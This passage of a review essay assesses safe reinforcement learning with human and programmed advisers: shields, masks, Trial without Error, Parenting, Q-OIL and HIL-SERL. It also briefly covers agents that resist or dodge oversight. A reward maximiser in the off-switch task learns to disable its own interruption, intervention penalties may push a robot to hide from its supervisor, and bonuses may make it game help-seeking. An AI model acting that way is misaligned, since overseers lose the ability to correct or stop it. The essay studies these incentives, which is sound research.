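The same paper tested the Actor-Advisor, in which a Double DQN critic advises a policy gradient actor. It used the table task, this time without the backup policy or heuristic, and a smaller Five Rooms grid of 20 by 18 cells. There, the agent moves one cell and loses 1 point per step, and the best route takes 35 steps. The critic trained every 16 steps on 512 stored experiences, while the actor updated its policy once every 16 episodes.

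On average over eight runs, the Actor-Advisor learned much faster than PPO and A3C, two widely used actor-critic methods. A third, ACER, needed more than 10,000 episodes, so Plisnier and colleagues left it out of the plot. The comparison with Double DQN alone is more informative because it shows whether the critic needs an actor. The two methods were about equally efficient overall, but the Actor-Advisor had an advantage early in training.

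The reported p-values for that early advantage are 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the table and 3.6 × 10⁻²⁶ in the grid. They overstate the certainty because each comes from a Wilcoxon test on 320 points (40 consecutive episodes from each of eight runs), and episodes within a run are not independent. The advantage may well be real, but with eight runs per method, a rank-sum test that counts each run once can't produce a p-value below about 0.0002.

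In a third experiment, an agent learned one version of the smaller grid until its policy was almost deterministic. Plisnier and colleagues then moved the two main doors and compared how three agents learned the new grid. One started from scratch, one was the original agent continuing with its existing policy, and one started from scratch with the old policy as its adviser. The advised agent learned much faster than the one that started without advice, while the original agent had great difficulty adjusting.

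The softmax formula may explain the old agent's difficulty, which Plisnier and colleagues call surprising. An agent that takes its preferred action with a probability of 99.9 per cent tries something else only once in a thousand steps, and its average updates are tiny. The advised agent avoids this because the old policy has only limited influence on it. When 1 is added to each of the old policy's probabilities, certainty about one of four actions raises that action's probability from 25 to 40 per cent in an agent that has learned nothing yet. This is apparently enough to help the new agent find the goal sooner, and the agent can still outweigh the old policy's advice near the doors that moved.

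### Compressors with many advisers

In the 2023 air-compressor study, Plisnier and colleagues tested old controllers as advisers in simulation. Three compressors supply air to a tank, and the agent has to keep the pressure between 3 and 5 bars using as little energy as possible. It chooses the motor speeds once a minute for 250 minutes of simulated time, without knowing how much air the users will need. Switching on a compressor uses as much extra energy as running it at full power for a minute.

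The learner was Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy method for continuous actions, so the study tests the product of two policies but not the directed policy gradient update. The researchers trained 16 controllers on 16 variants of the system, with different tanks and compressors. A new agent then learned to control another variant with 1, 4 or 16 of these controllers as advisers. In the long run, all the advised agents did better than one that loaded an old controller and continued training it. More advisers helped mainly early in training, and final performance was similar for all three numbers of advisers.

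A few episodes into training, however, the advised agents' performance dropped sharply before recovering, while the loaded controller's did not. Plisnier and colleagues attribute the drop to the good advice itself. The critic was trained only on good actions, so it rates all actions as good, and the learned policy settles arbitrarily on one that may be bad.

The advisers do not prevent this, probably because they only select among candidates from the learned policy. Once the policy concentrates on a narrow range of bad motor speeds, every candidate comes from that range. An adviser that could add its own candidates would not have this limitation.

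The simulation also has a backup policy that runs all three motors at full speed for one step when the pressure falls below 3 bars. Counting its takeovers would be a natural way to measure safety, but the study reports only returns. Each takeover lowers the return because it uses a lot of energy, but ordinary energy waste lowers it too, so the return curves can't show how close the agents came to losing pressure during the drop.

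### Masks and penalties on larger maps

The masking experiments by Huang and Ontañón in μRTS show how masks and penalties cope as more actions become impossible. Larger maps have more squares without a usable unit, so a larger share of orders is invalid. Each agent had 500,000 steps to learn, and harvesting everything near its base earns 40 points. The results below are averages over four runs, with the share of training needed to solve the task in brackets where an agent solved it:

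| Map | Correct masks | Faulty update | Best penalty | Masks removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 (9%) | 59.6 (12%) | 40.0 (14%) | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (14%) | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (31%) | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 (18%) | 38.5 (49%) | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The faulty update, which ignores the mask when learning, performs about as well as the correct update on small maps but does worse by comparison as the masks remove more actions. This pattern is consistent with the mismatch between the two policies causing the gap.

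Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and only at the right size. Agents solved the task with a penalty of 0.01 points per invalid order, while a penalty of 0.1 led to a return of 30. With a penalty of 1 point, agents issued no invalid orders but also harvested nothing, so the number of violations alone is not enough to judge an agent.

Masked agents found their first reward after 250 to 400 steps on every map. Agents with penalties needed about 2,000 to 17,000 steps, because they had to find a valid order by trial and error before they could learn anything about harvesting.

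When Huang and Ontañón removed the masks after training, agents on the three larger maps chose squares without a usable unit between 129 and 165 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps. The agents still harvested something because an invalid order in μRTS only wastes time. If each invalid order ended the episode, as a fall off a table might, hardly any episode would get past the first few steps. Because the masks only enforce the game's rules, the experiment measures learning speed, not safety.

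### Violations under logic shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* reports both returns and violations. The agents played three games, each in two versions. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid with stationary fires. Pac-Man replaces the fires with moving ghosts. In Car Racing, the agent must drive around a track without touching the grass. Yang and colleagues trained every agent for 600,000 steps and repeated each run with five random seeds.

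They compared their method with an unshielded PPO agent and with a rejecting shield, which vetoes unsafe actions until the agent proposes a safe one. With perfect sensors, the violations accumulated during training were as follows, on a scale where 1 is a fixed maximum for each game:

| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield | Logic shield without safety loss | Full logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
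| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pac-Man, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Car, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Car, curvier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The paper reports that the full method had 50.2 per cent fewer violations than the unshielded agent and 25.7 per cent fewer than the rejecting shield. These percentages do not follow from the results in the table. They seem to be differences in points on the normalised scale, because the paper's percentages for returns match such differences exactly. The average violations differ by 44 and 24 points, which are relative reductions of 57 and 41 per cent. The three agents had similar returns, with the full logic shield's slightly higher.

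The normalised scale also makes it hard to see how many accidents remained. In Pac-Man, a value of 1 stands for 7,000 violations with one ghost and 15,000 with two, so the full logic shield still allowed about 4,500 and 8,700 collisions respectively. It was the safest method in these tests, or tied for safest, but a physical robot could not withstand that many collisions during training.

#### When a shield makes things worse

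In Car Racing, the rejecting shield led to more violations than no shield (0.76 against 0.58). Yang and colleagues report an 18 per cent increase, which is again a difference in points; the relative increase is 31 per cent. They explain that the shield's sensors detect grass in front, to the left and to the right, but not the car's speed, so an action that looks safe can still send a fast car off the track. In their view, an agent has to act somewhat unsafely to learn about this inertia, but the rejecting shield relies completely on the sensors.

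Results from a variant of the rejecting shield that accepts any action with probability ε partly support this explanation. In both car games with noisy sensors, the shield did best at ε = 0.5, when it let half of all proposals through unchecked. On the smoother track, this cut violations from 0.82 to 0.47. In the other games, raising ε mostly increased violations.

The learning rule is another possible explanation. With perfect sensors, both shields amount to the same mask, so according to the published formulas, the logic shield without its safety loss differs from the rejecting shield only in the update. This version of the logic shield correctly uses the probabilities of the masked policy, as directed policy gradient does, while the rejecting shield uses those of the unmasked policy. The logic shield had fewer violations in five of the six games and tied in the other. It also had higher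 returns in all six, averaging 0.73 against 0.60. This suggests that updating with the unmasked probabilities can harm safety as well as learning when the adviser's rules miss some of the danger.

The same formulas imply that the safety loss is zero when the sensors are perfect, so adding it should change nothing. Yet on the smoother track, adding it lowered violations from 0.58 to 0.21. Either results vary greatly between seeds or the program did something that the formulas leave out, and either would weaken the comparison of the two updates.

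#### Sensor noise, safety weight and look-ahead

The noisy sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99 per cent. The rejecting shield has to round their readings to 0 or 1, while the logic shield can use the probabilities directly. On average, the rejecting shield had slightly fewer violations with noisy sensors than with perfect ones (0.55 against 0.58), and the gap between the two shields stayed about the same. So rounding can't be the main reason for that gap, although Yang and colleagues argue that it harms safety.

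The coefficient α sets the weight of the safety loss. Averaged over the six games with noisy sensors, it had this effect:

| α | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A small weight removes more than a quarter of the violations and barely lowers the return. Larger weights only reduce the return, and the largest one makes the agent worse on both measures. Yang and colleagues don't explain why giving safety more weight leads to more violations. For each game, they tried five values of α and chose the one with the fewest violations before comparing their method with the others. The plain rejecting shield had no such setting, so part of its disadvantage may come from this selection.

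In Pac-Man, most of the benefit of having the shield look further ahead came from the second step, which lowered violations from 0.82 to 0.65 and raised the return from 0.81 to 0.85. A third step lowered violations only to 0.57, and each evaluation took about eight times as long as with two steps.

### Asking a simulated parent

In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige counted deaths during training and how often the agent used human input. Their agent has to reach a goal on a small island without stepping into the surrounding water. It learns from *guidance*, which a parent gives before an action, and from *preferences*, which the parent gives afterwards by comparing two recorded clips of the agent's behaviour.

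Guidance works as follows:

1. The agent looks at the four neighbouring cells and counts how many times it has already asked for guidance in the same surroundings, f.
2. It asks again with probability p^f, where p is a setting between 0 and 1. In new surroundings f is 0, so it always asks.
3. If it asks, it draws two different actions from its policy and shows them to the parent.
4. The parent picks one, calls them equally good, or rejects both, in which case the agent draws again.
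5. The agent carries out the chosen action and stores the answer for training.

With p = 0.5, the agent asks half the time after one earlier question in the same surroundings and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it still asks 90 per cent of the time after ten.

Training makes the parent's choice more likely. If the parent prefers action a to action b, the loss is −log [π(a) / (π(a) + π(b))]. Directed policy gradient has the same loss when the mask allows only a and b, the agent takes a, and the return is 1. The difference is that here the parent makes the choice and the parent's answer is the training signal, whereas a directive produces no update.

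Frye and Feige trained each kind of agent 1,000 times until it found the best policy. The averages, with standard deviations, were:

| Learner | Deaths in training | Guidance questions | Preference questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with rewards only | 2,300 ± 700 | none | none |
| Preferences only | 47 ± 14 | none | 51 ± 13 |
| Guidance with p = 0.5, and preferences | 15 ± 7 | 25 ± 5 | 6 ± 5 |
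| Guidance with p = 0.99, and preferences | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 49 ± 8 | 0 |

The second and last rows are the clearest evidence in these experiments that when an agent asks for advice matters. Both agents asked the parent about 50 questions. The agent that asked after acting died 47 times on average, and the one that asked before acting died less than once. This supports the objection that Plisnier and colleagues raised against feedback in 2018, although Frye and Feige tested a different algorithm.

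Even the cautious agent died an average of 0.6 times per training run. If deaths occurred independently, about 45 per cent of runs had at least one. After its first question in given surroundings, the agent sometimes acts there without asking, and its policy may still assign some probability to moving into the water.

An agent that only obeys its parent can't do better than the parent, so Frye and Feige let the parent judge progressively longer clips. They tested this in a garden where the agent waters dry plants. The parent's own strategy watered about two plants in ten steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning watered more than five. The agent came close to the reinforcement learning result after asking 4,000 questions, 1,000 at each of four clip lengths. Answering that many is easy for a program but a lot of work for a person.

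The experiments also included the off-switch task, in which a reward maximiser learns to disable its own interruption. After 50 questions, none of 100 agents pressed the button to do this. The designers had programmed the simulated parent never to prefer pressing it, so the result shows that the agents adopted this preference, but not that a real parent would notice the problem.

### What a program can't stand in for

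The teacher in Five Rooms knows the correct door in every room, and the parent on the island calculates exactly how much reward each clip is worth compared with what the parent's own safe strategy would earn. A real person would lack this information. Frye and Feige acknowledge that this assumes perfect feedback and call for tests with people in more complicated environments.

The programs are also free of most human errors. The 2018 teacher has a setting for wrong advice, and the paper concludes that the method is robust to errors but reports no experiment that varies this setting. The best evidence on imperfect advice comes from the old policies that advised agents in a changed grid or on a different compressor. These policies give the same wrong advice whenever the same situation occurs, so an agent can learn where to disregard them. A tired or distracted person's errors depend on the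 time instead of the state, so an agent that observes only the state can't learn to predict them.

None of these simulations tests reaction time, because each one pauses until the adviser answers. In the table task, the backup policy knows the robot's exact position and acts within the same step, whereas a person watching a moving robot first has to notice the danger.

Counting interventions also understates the work a human adviser would have to do. A program can advise on a random 5 per cent of decisions and ignore the rest, but a person who helps equally often still has to watch the other 95 per cent, unless the agent asks for help, as it does in Parenting. However, a person who saved their advice for the choices that matter, rather than giving it at random, could help more with 1,000 interventions than the program did. The simulated results therefore do not give an upper limit on what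 human advice can achieve.

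## Experiments with people and physical robots

No published trial appears to have had people advise a directed policy gradient agent, in simulation or on a physical robot. The closest is the 2018 teacher program that Plisnier and colleagues modelled on a few real people. In studies of related methods, however, people blocked an agent's actions or took over its controls. These studies test whether the adviser notices problems in time, gives good advice, and gives the same advice whenever the agent is in the same state, all of which directed policy gradient also assumes.

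### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could get an agent through training without a single catastrophe. They call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person checks it before it reaches the game.
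2. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The program stores the situation, the proposal and the person's decision.
4. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. It replaces the person and stays on for the rest of training.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, with the games slowed down. Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so they picked one outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong, the paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. An overseer can prevent each of these outcomes at the last moment without being good at the game. Many accidents have to be prevented earlier. A lost point in Pong, for example,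 may result from a mistake hundreds of frames before.

Without oversight, the agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they had none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The remaining deaths occurred because the Blocker failed in situations that looked unlike its training examples. The agent found these situations because dying at the right moment could raise its score.

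Human error caused some of the trouble. An earlier Road Runner Blocker allowed 0.002 deaths per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, and the death rate dropped by a factor of 20. Even people who had designed the experiment and were watching a slowed-down game made enough mistakes to raise the death rate substantially. In directed policy gradient, such a mistake would be a wrong mask.

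Saunders and colleagues also tested what happens when blocking stops after the first 4.5 hours but the penalties continue. In Pong and Road Runner, the agent kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than anything it could earn in an episode. For Pong, the researchers attribute this to forgetting, because once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer gets examples of what happens there, and later updates can undo what it learned. In an agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent.

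To separate forgetting from random exploration, they counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe per episode while the Blocker was on:

| How the agent chooses actions | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while learning continued. An agent that keeps learning therefore still needs its guard, even after it has learned to avoid the danger. A directed policy gradient agent would probably depend on the guard even more, because a blocked action leads to neither a penalty nor an update.

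### What the watching costs

The overseer's time is the time needed to judge one observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

That figure is low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. Training a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is already safer.

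Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can die by walking off a ledge. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and overseeing that many frames would take a person at least a year. The researchers concluded that their implementation would not scale to more complex environments.

In the Road Runner experiment, the human overseer could stop after a few hours because a classifier had learned from their decisions. Directed policy gradient has no such classifier, so a human adviser who is responsible for safety has to stay throughout training. The early Road Runner agent had played 16 million frames when its death rate rose, and judging that many frames at 0.8 seconds each would take about 150 days. A backup policy avoids this human work, but only for dangers that an engineer can describe in advance.

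*Trial without Error* suggests calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The component that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe, and this same requirement made the Blocker difficult to train.

### When people step in

People do not seem to intervene the way most simulated advisers do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people with experience controlling robots remotely to supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The participants watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in three dimensions. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of them.

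The researchers trained a separate agent on each task until it performed well, then used its value estimates to judge the interventions. The robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but over the preceding steps the robot had made little progress or had lost ground. People apparently reacted to a stretch of poor behaviour rather than to a single bad action.

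The study's protocol may have contributed to this result, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or not making progress. Recent progress is also a weak predictor of any particular intervention. On held-out test data, a model based on recent progress identified 61 per cent of the interventions, but fewer than one in five of its predictions were correct. A model based on the quality of the current action did worse, identifying 45 per cent of the interventions, with about one in nine of its predictions correct.

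In the earlier paper *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues similarly proposed that people judge an action relative to how the learner currently behaves. For example, a teacher may praise a clumsy turn by a beginner but criticise the same turn by a robot that usually does better.

A supervisor who reacts to the robot's recent progress or general level gives different advice in the same state at different times. A directed policy gradient agent can't learn to predict such advice from the state, just as it can't predict a tired supervisor's errors. Calculations that assume fixed weights, such as how long it takes to outweigh bad soft advice, also no longer apply.

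For safety, the timing of human advice matters more than the mathematics. A robot driving quickly towards the edge of a table doesn't look stuck, so a person who waits until it does may advise it too late. The tasks in *Q-OIL* had no edge or other hazard, so they don't show whether people would react faster to danger than to a lack of progress.

### How good the corrections are

The corrections were often poor. The robot needed an estimated 3.16 times as many steps to finish after a human correction as after the best available action. For demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task, the estimated ratio was 1.91. About 30 per cent of the interventions left the robot further from the goal than before. The human's action was better than the robot's proposed action in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

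These numbers probably make people look worse than they are. The measure of performance is a learned estimate, and the participants could only move and grip, not rotate the hand. Some may also have been following a different but workable plan. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the example of an object that the robot can grasp from the left or the right. Someone who starts moving the robot to the other side loses time according to the estimate, even though they haven't made a mistake.

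If a third or more of a supervisor's corrections are no better than what the agent would have done, soft advice from that supervisor is better than directives for speeding up learning. Preventing accidents still requires directives or masks.

The study also casts doubt on tests with simulated advisers. Four people supervised robots that learned by six different methods, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors: one that intervened at random, one that reacted to individual bad actions, and one that reacted to stalled progress. Only the last produced the same ranking as the people. A random ordering of six methods would match with a probability of 1 in 720, so the match is unlikely to be luck, though the human ranking is based on only four people.

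The main evidence for directed policy gradient in 2018 came from Five Rooms, where the teacher spoke at random moments. With human teachers, the gap between advice and reward shaping could be larger or smaller than in that experiment, or even reversed.

### Correcting a robot arm

Human corrections have worked well on physical robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains a classifier to recognise success from camera images. The robot then practises, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse when necessary.

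For comparison, Luo and colleagues used HG-DAgger, a method that trains the robot to imitate the corrections. It received a similar number of demonstrations and corrections. These are some of the results, from 100 trials per task:

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Car dashboard assembly | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
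| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Timing belt assembly | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Even after a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which would be too high for a production line but is excellent after two hours of practice. The robots also took 5.4 seconds per task on average, down from 9.6 with imitation.

The corrections mattered more than the demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of trials and never completed the dashboard task. However, it did learn to flip an object in a pan without corrections.

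The share of time under human control fell to zero during training in the tasks for which Luo and colleagues show curves. They take this as a sign that the robot needed less help, and the final tests without an operator support this interpretation. However, the share fell partly because the operators deliberately intervened less as the robot improved. Luo and colleagues also found that the robot learned faster when the operators made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

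Besides the human operator, a low-level controller limited how hard the arm could push, so that even random actions would be safe enough at the start of training. The operator was probably not the main safeguard. Luo and colleagues say that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and as evidence they show that the assembled computer started up. The main measures are success, speed, training time and interventions, not collisions, dropped parts or emergency stops, so we can't tell from the results how many accidents the operator prevented.

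### What a learner can take from a correction

HIL-SERL learns from the human's action, which directed policy gradient can't do when the action is a directive. Its learning is off-policy, so it can update the value of an action whether the robot or the operator chose it. To estimate what follows, it samples the next action from the robot's own policy. The system can also reuse old experience. It keeps human corrections in two stores, one for demonstrations and one for all experience, and draws half of every training batch from each, so corrections count for more in training than their share of the robot's time.

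Suppose the robot tilts the memory card, the operator straightens it, and the robot then inserts it. HIL-SERL can learn that straightening a tilted card has a high value and make its policy more likely to do so. Tilting the card gets a high value only if the robot's own policy can be expected to recover from the tilt.

Directed policy gradient would instead make the robot more likely to tilt the card again after the same episode, because the robot chose the tilt freely and then succeeded. It would make no update for the straightening, which was a directive. Reinforcing the tilt is correct only if the operator will always be there to straighten the card, and not if the operator intends to leave.

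HIL-SERL has a milder form of the same problem. Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that guide the robot all the way to success, especially early in training, because such interventions make the value estimates too high and learning unstable.

In the terms of Langlois and Everitt, the HIL-SERL update resembles virtual SARSA, since it assumes that the robot's own policy chooses the next action. If the resemblance holds for a neural network, the robot should learn neither to avoid overrides nor to seek them. Several related methods give up this neutrality and treat an override as a reward or a penalty:

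| Method | What the learner does with an override |
|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Penalises the action that the agent proposed |
| RLIF | Penalises the behaviour that led to the takeover |
| HIL-SERL | Learns the value of the human's action |
| Proxy value propagation | Trains the critic to prefer the human's action |
| Q-OIL | Adds a bonus to the human's action and imitates it slightly |
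| Directed policy gradient | Makes no update at that step |

Li and colleagues let a person take over from the agent in simulated driving. Peng and colleagues followed this work with proxy value propagation in 2023. RLIF uses the takeover itself as a signal, so it works even when the person's correction is poor. But penalizing a robot whenever someone intervenes gives it an incentive to stay out of the supervisor's sight.

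The bonus in Q-OIL could encourage a robot to seek help instead of finishing the task. If each overridden step earns 0.5 and success earns 1, a robot that gets stuck and waits for ten steps of help collects more than one that finishes the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two critics. The *task critic* learns from the ordinary reward alone. The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus for an overridden step but uses the task critic's estimate of the value of everything after that step. The bonus therefore raises the value of the human's action but not of the states that lead to an override. With a single critic, success declined as the researchers raised the bonus.

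### More recent robot studies

Later studies mostly try to get the same results from fewer corrections. In the comparison with four human supervisors, each method had 8,000 to 12,000 steps to learn a simulated task. Q-OIL did best, while HIL-SERL learned almost nothing. This suggests that the perfect scores from 2024 depend on enough practice, but it doesn't contradict them, because the methods had few steps to learn and a rival group ran the test.

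Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained robot model on two tasks for a pair of arms. They compared it with a similar method that has no bonus:

| Task | Method | Completed | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | Without bonus | 0 of 30 | 25.2% |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | Q-OIL | 15 of 30 | 18.1% |
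| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Without bonus | 3 of 10 | 23.8% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 7 of 10 | 10.7% |

The difference on the first task is too large to be due to chance in the test episodes. On the second task, two equally good robots would differ by this much about 18 per cent of the time. Neither comparison shows how much the outcome would vary if the researchers repeated the training with another operator.

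Other researchers automate some of the operator's work. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when the robot is exploring unproductively and steer it back. They report 57 per cent fewer human interventions than with earlier methods, and an average success rate 8.6 per cent higher. The model resembles the Blocker from 2017, but detects wasted effort rather than danger. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), automates the decisions about when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but keeps human takeover as an outer safety layer.

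None of this shows how many accidents a method allows. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses five physical tasks to test another way of learning from corrections, and measures online learning by success without help, human intervention and speed. Q-OIL confines the arm to a safe box and reports success and effort. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), the operator triggers an emergency reset when the robot enters a dangerous state that a correction can't fix. Counting these resets would be easy and would show how often supervision had come too late.

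### Attention, delay and workload

These studies involved few people, most of them experts. The two overseers in *Trial without Error* helped to write the paper. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* had controlled robots before, and one person supervised the tests on the single-arm robot. The main findings held for all eight participants. Even if they were a random sample of experienced operators, this result would be compatible with up to 31 per cent of such operators behaving differently. It is even weaker evidence about the co-workers and clients whom Plisnier and colleagues had in mind, who may never have used a SpaceMouse.

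The studies mainly show how to avoid the problem of delayed human reactions. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down, which is impossible with a falling object. Luo and colleagues used no corrections when their robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, because intervening in such a fast movement was impractical. Where people did correct robots in real time, the tasks were slow, and limits on force or movement meant that a late reaction did little harm. That is a sensible way to build a robot cell, but it leaves open how often a person would react in time without slow tasks and such limits.

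There is just as little evidence about how well people stay attentive. Most of the robot training took one to two and a half hours, and the Atari overseers worked for about four and a half hours. Nobody had to stay alert for weeks while almost nothing happened, as the overseer of a nearly safe robot would. However, the wrong labels in Road Runner show that attentive experts make mistakes within hours.

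The published figures understate the operator's workload, as the counts of simulated interventions did. Teegavarapu and colleagues define effort as the share of steps under human control, which leaves out watching the robot and resetting objects by hand between attempts. *HiL-ResRL* likewise claims that its design reduces workload and stress because the operator steers less. Fewer interventions probably make the job less tiring, but not shorter.
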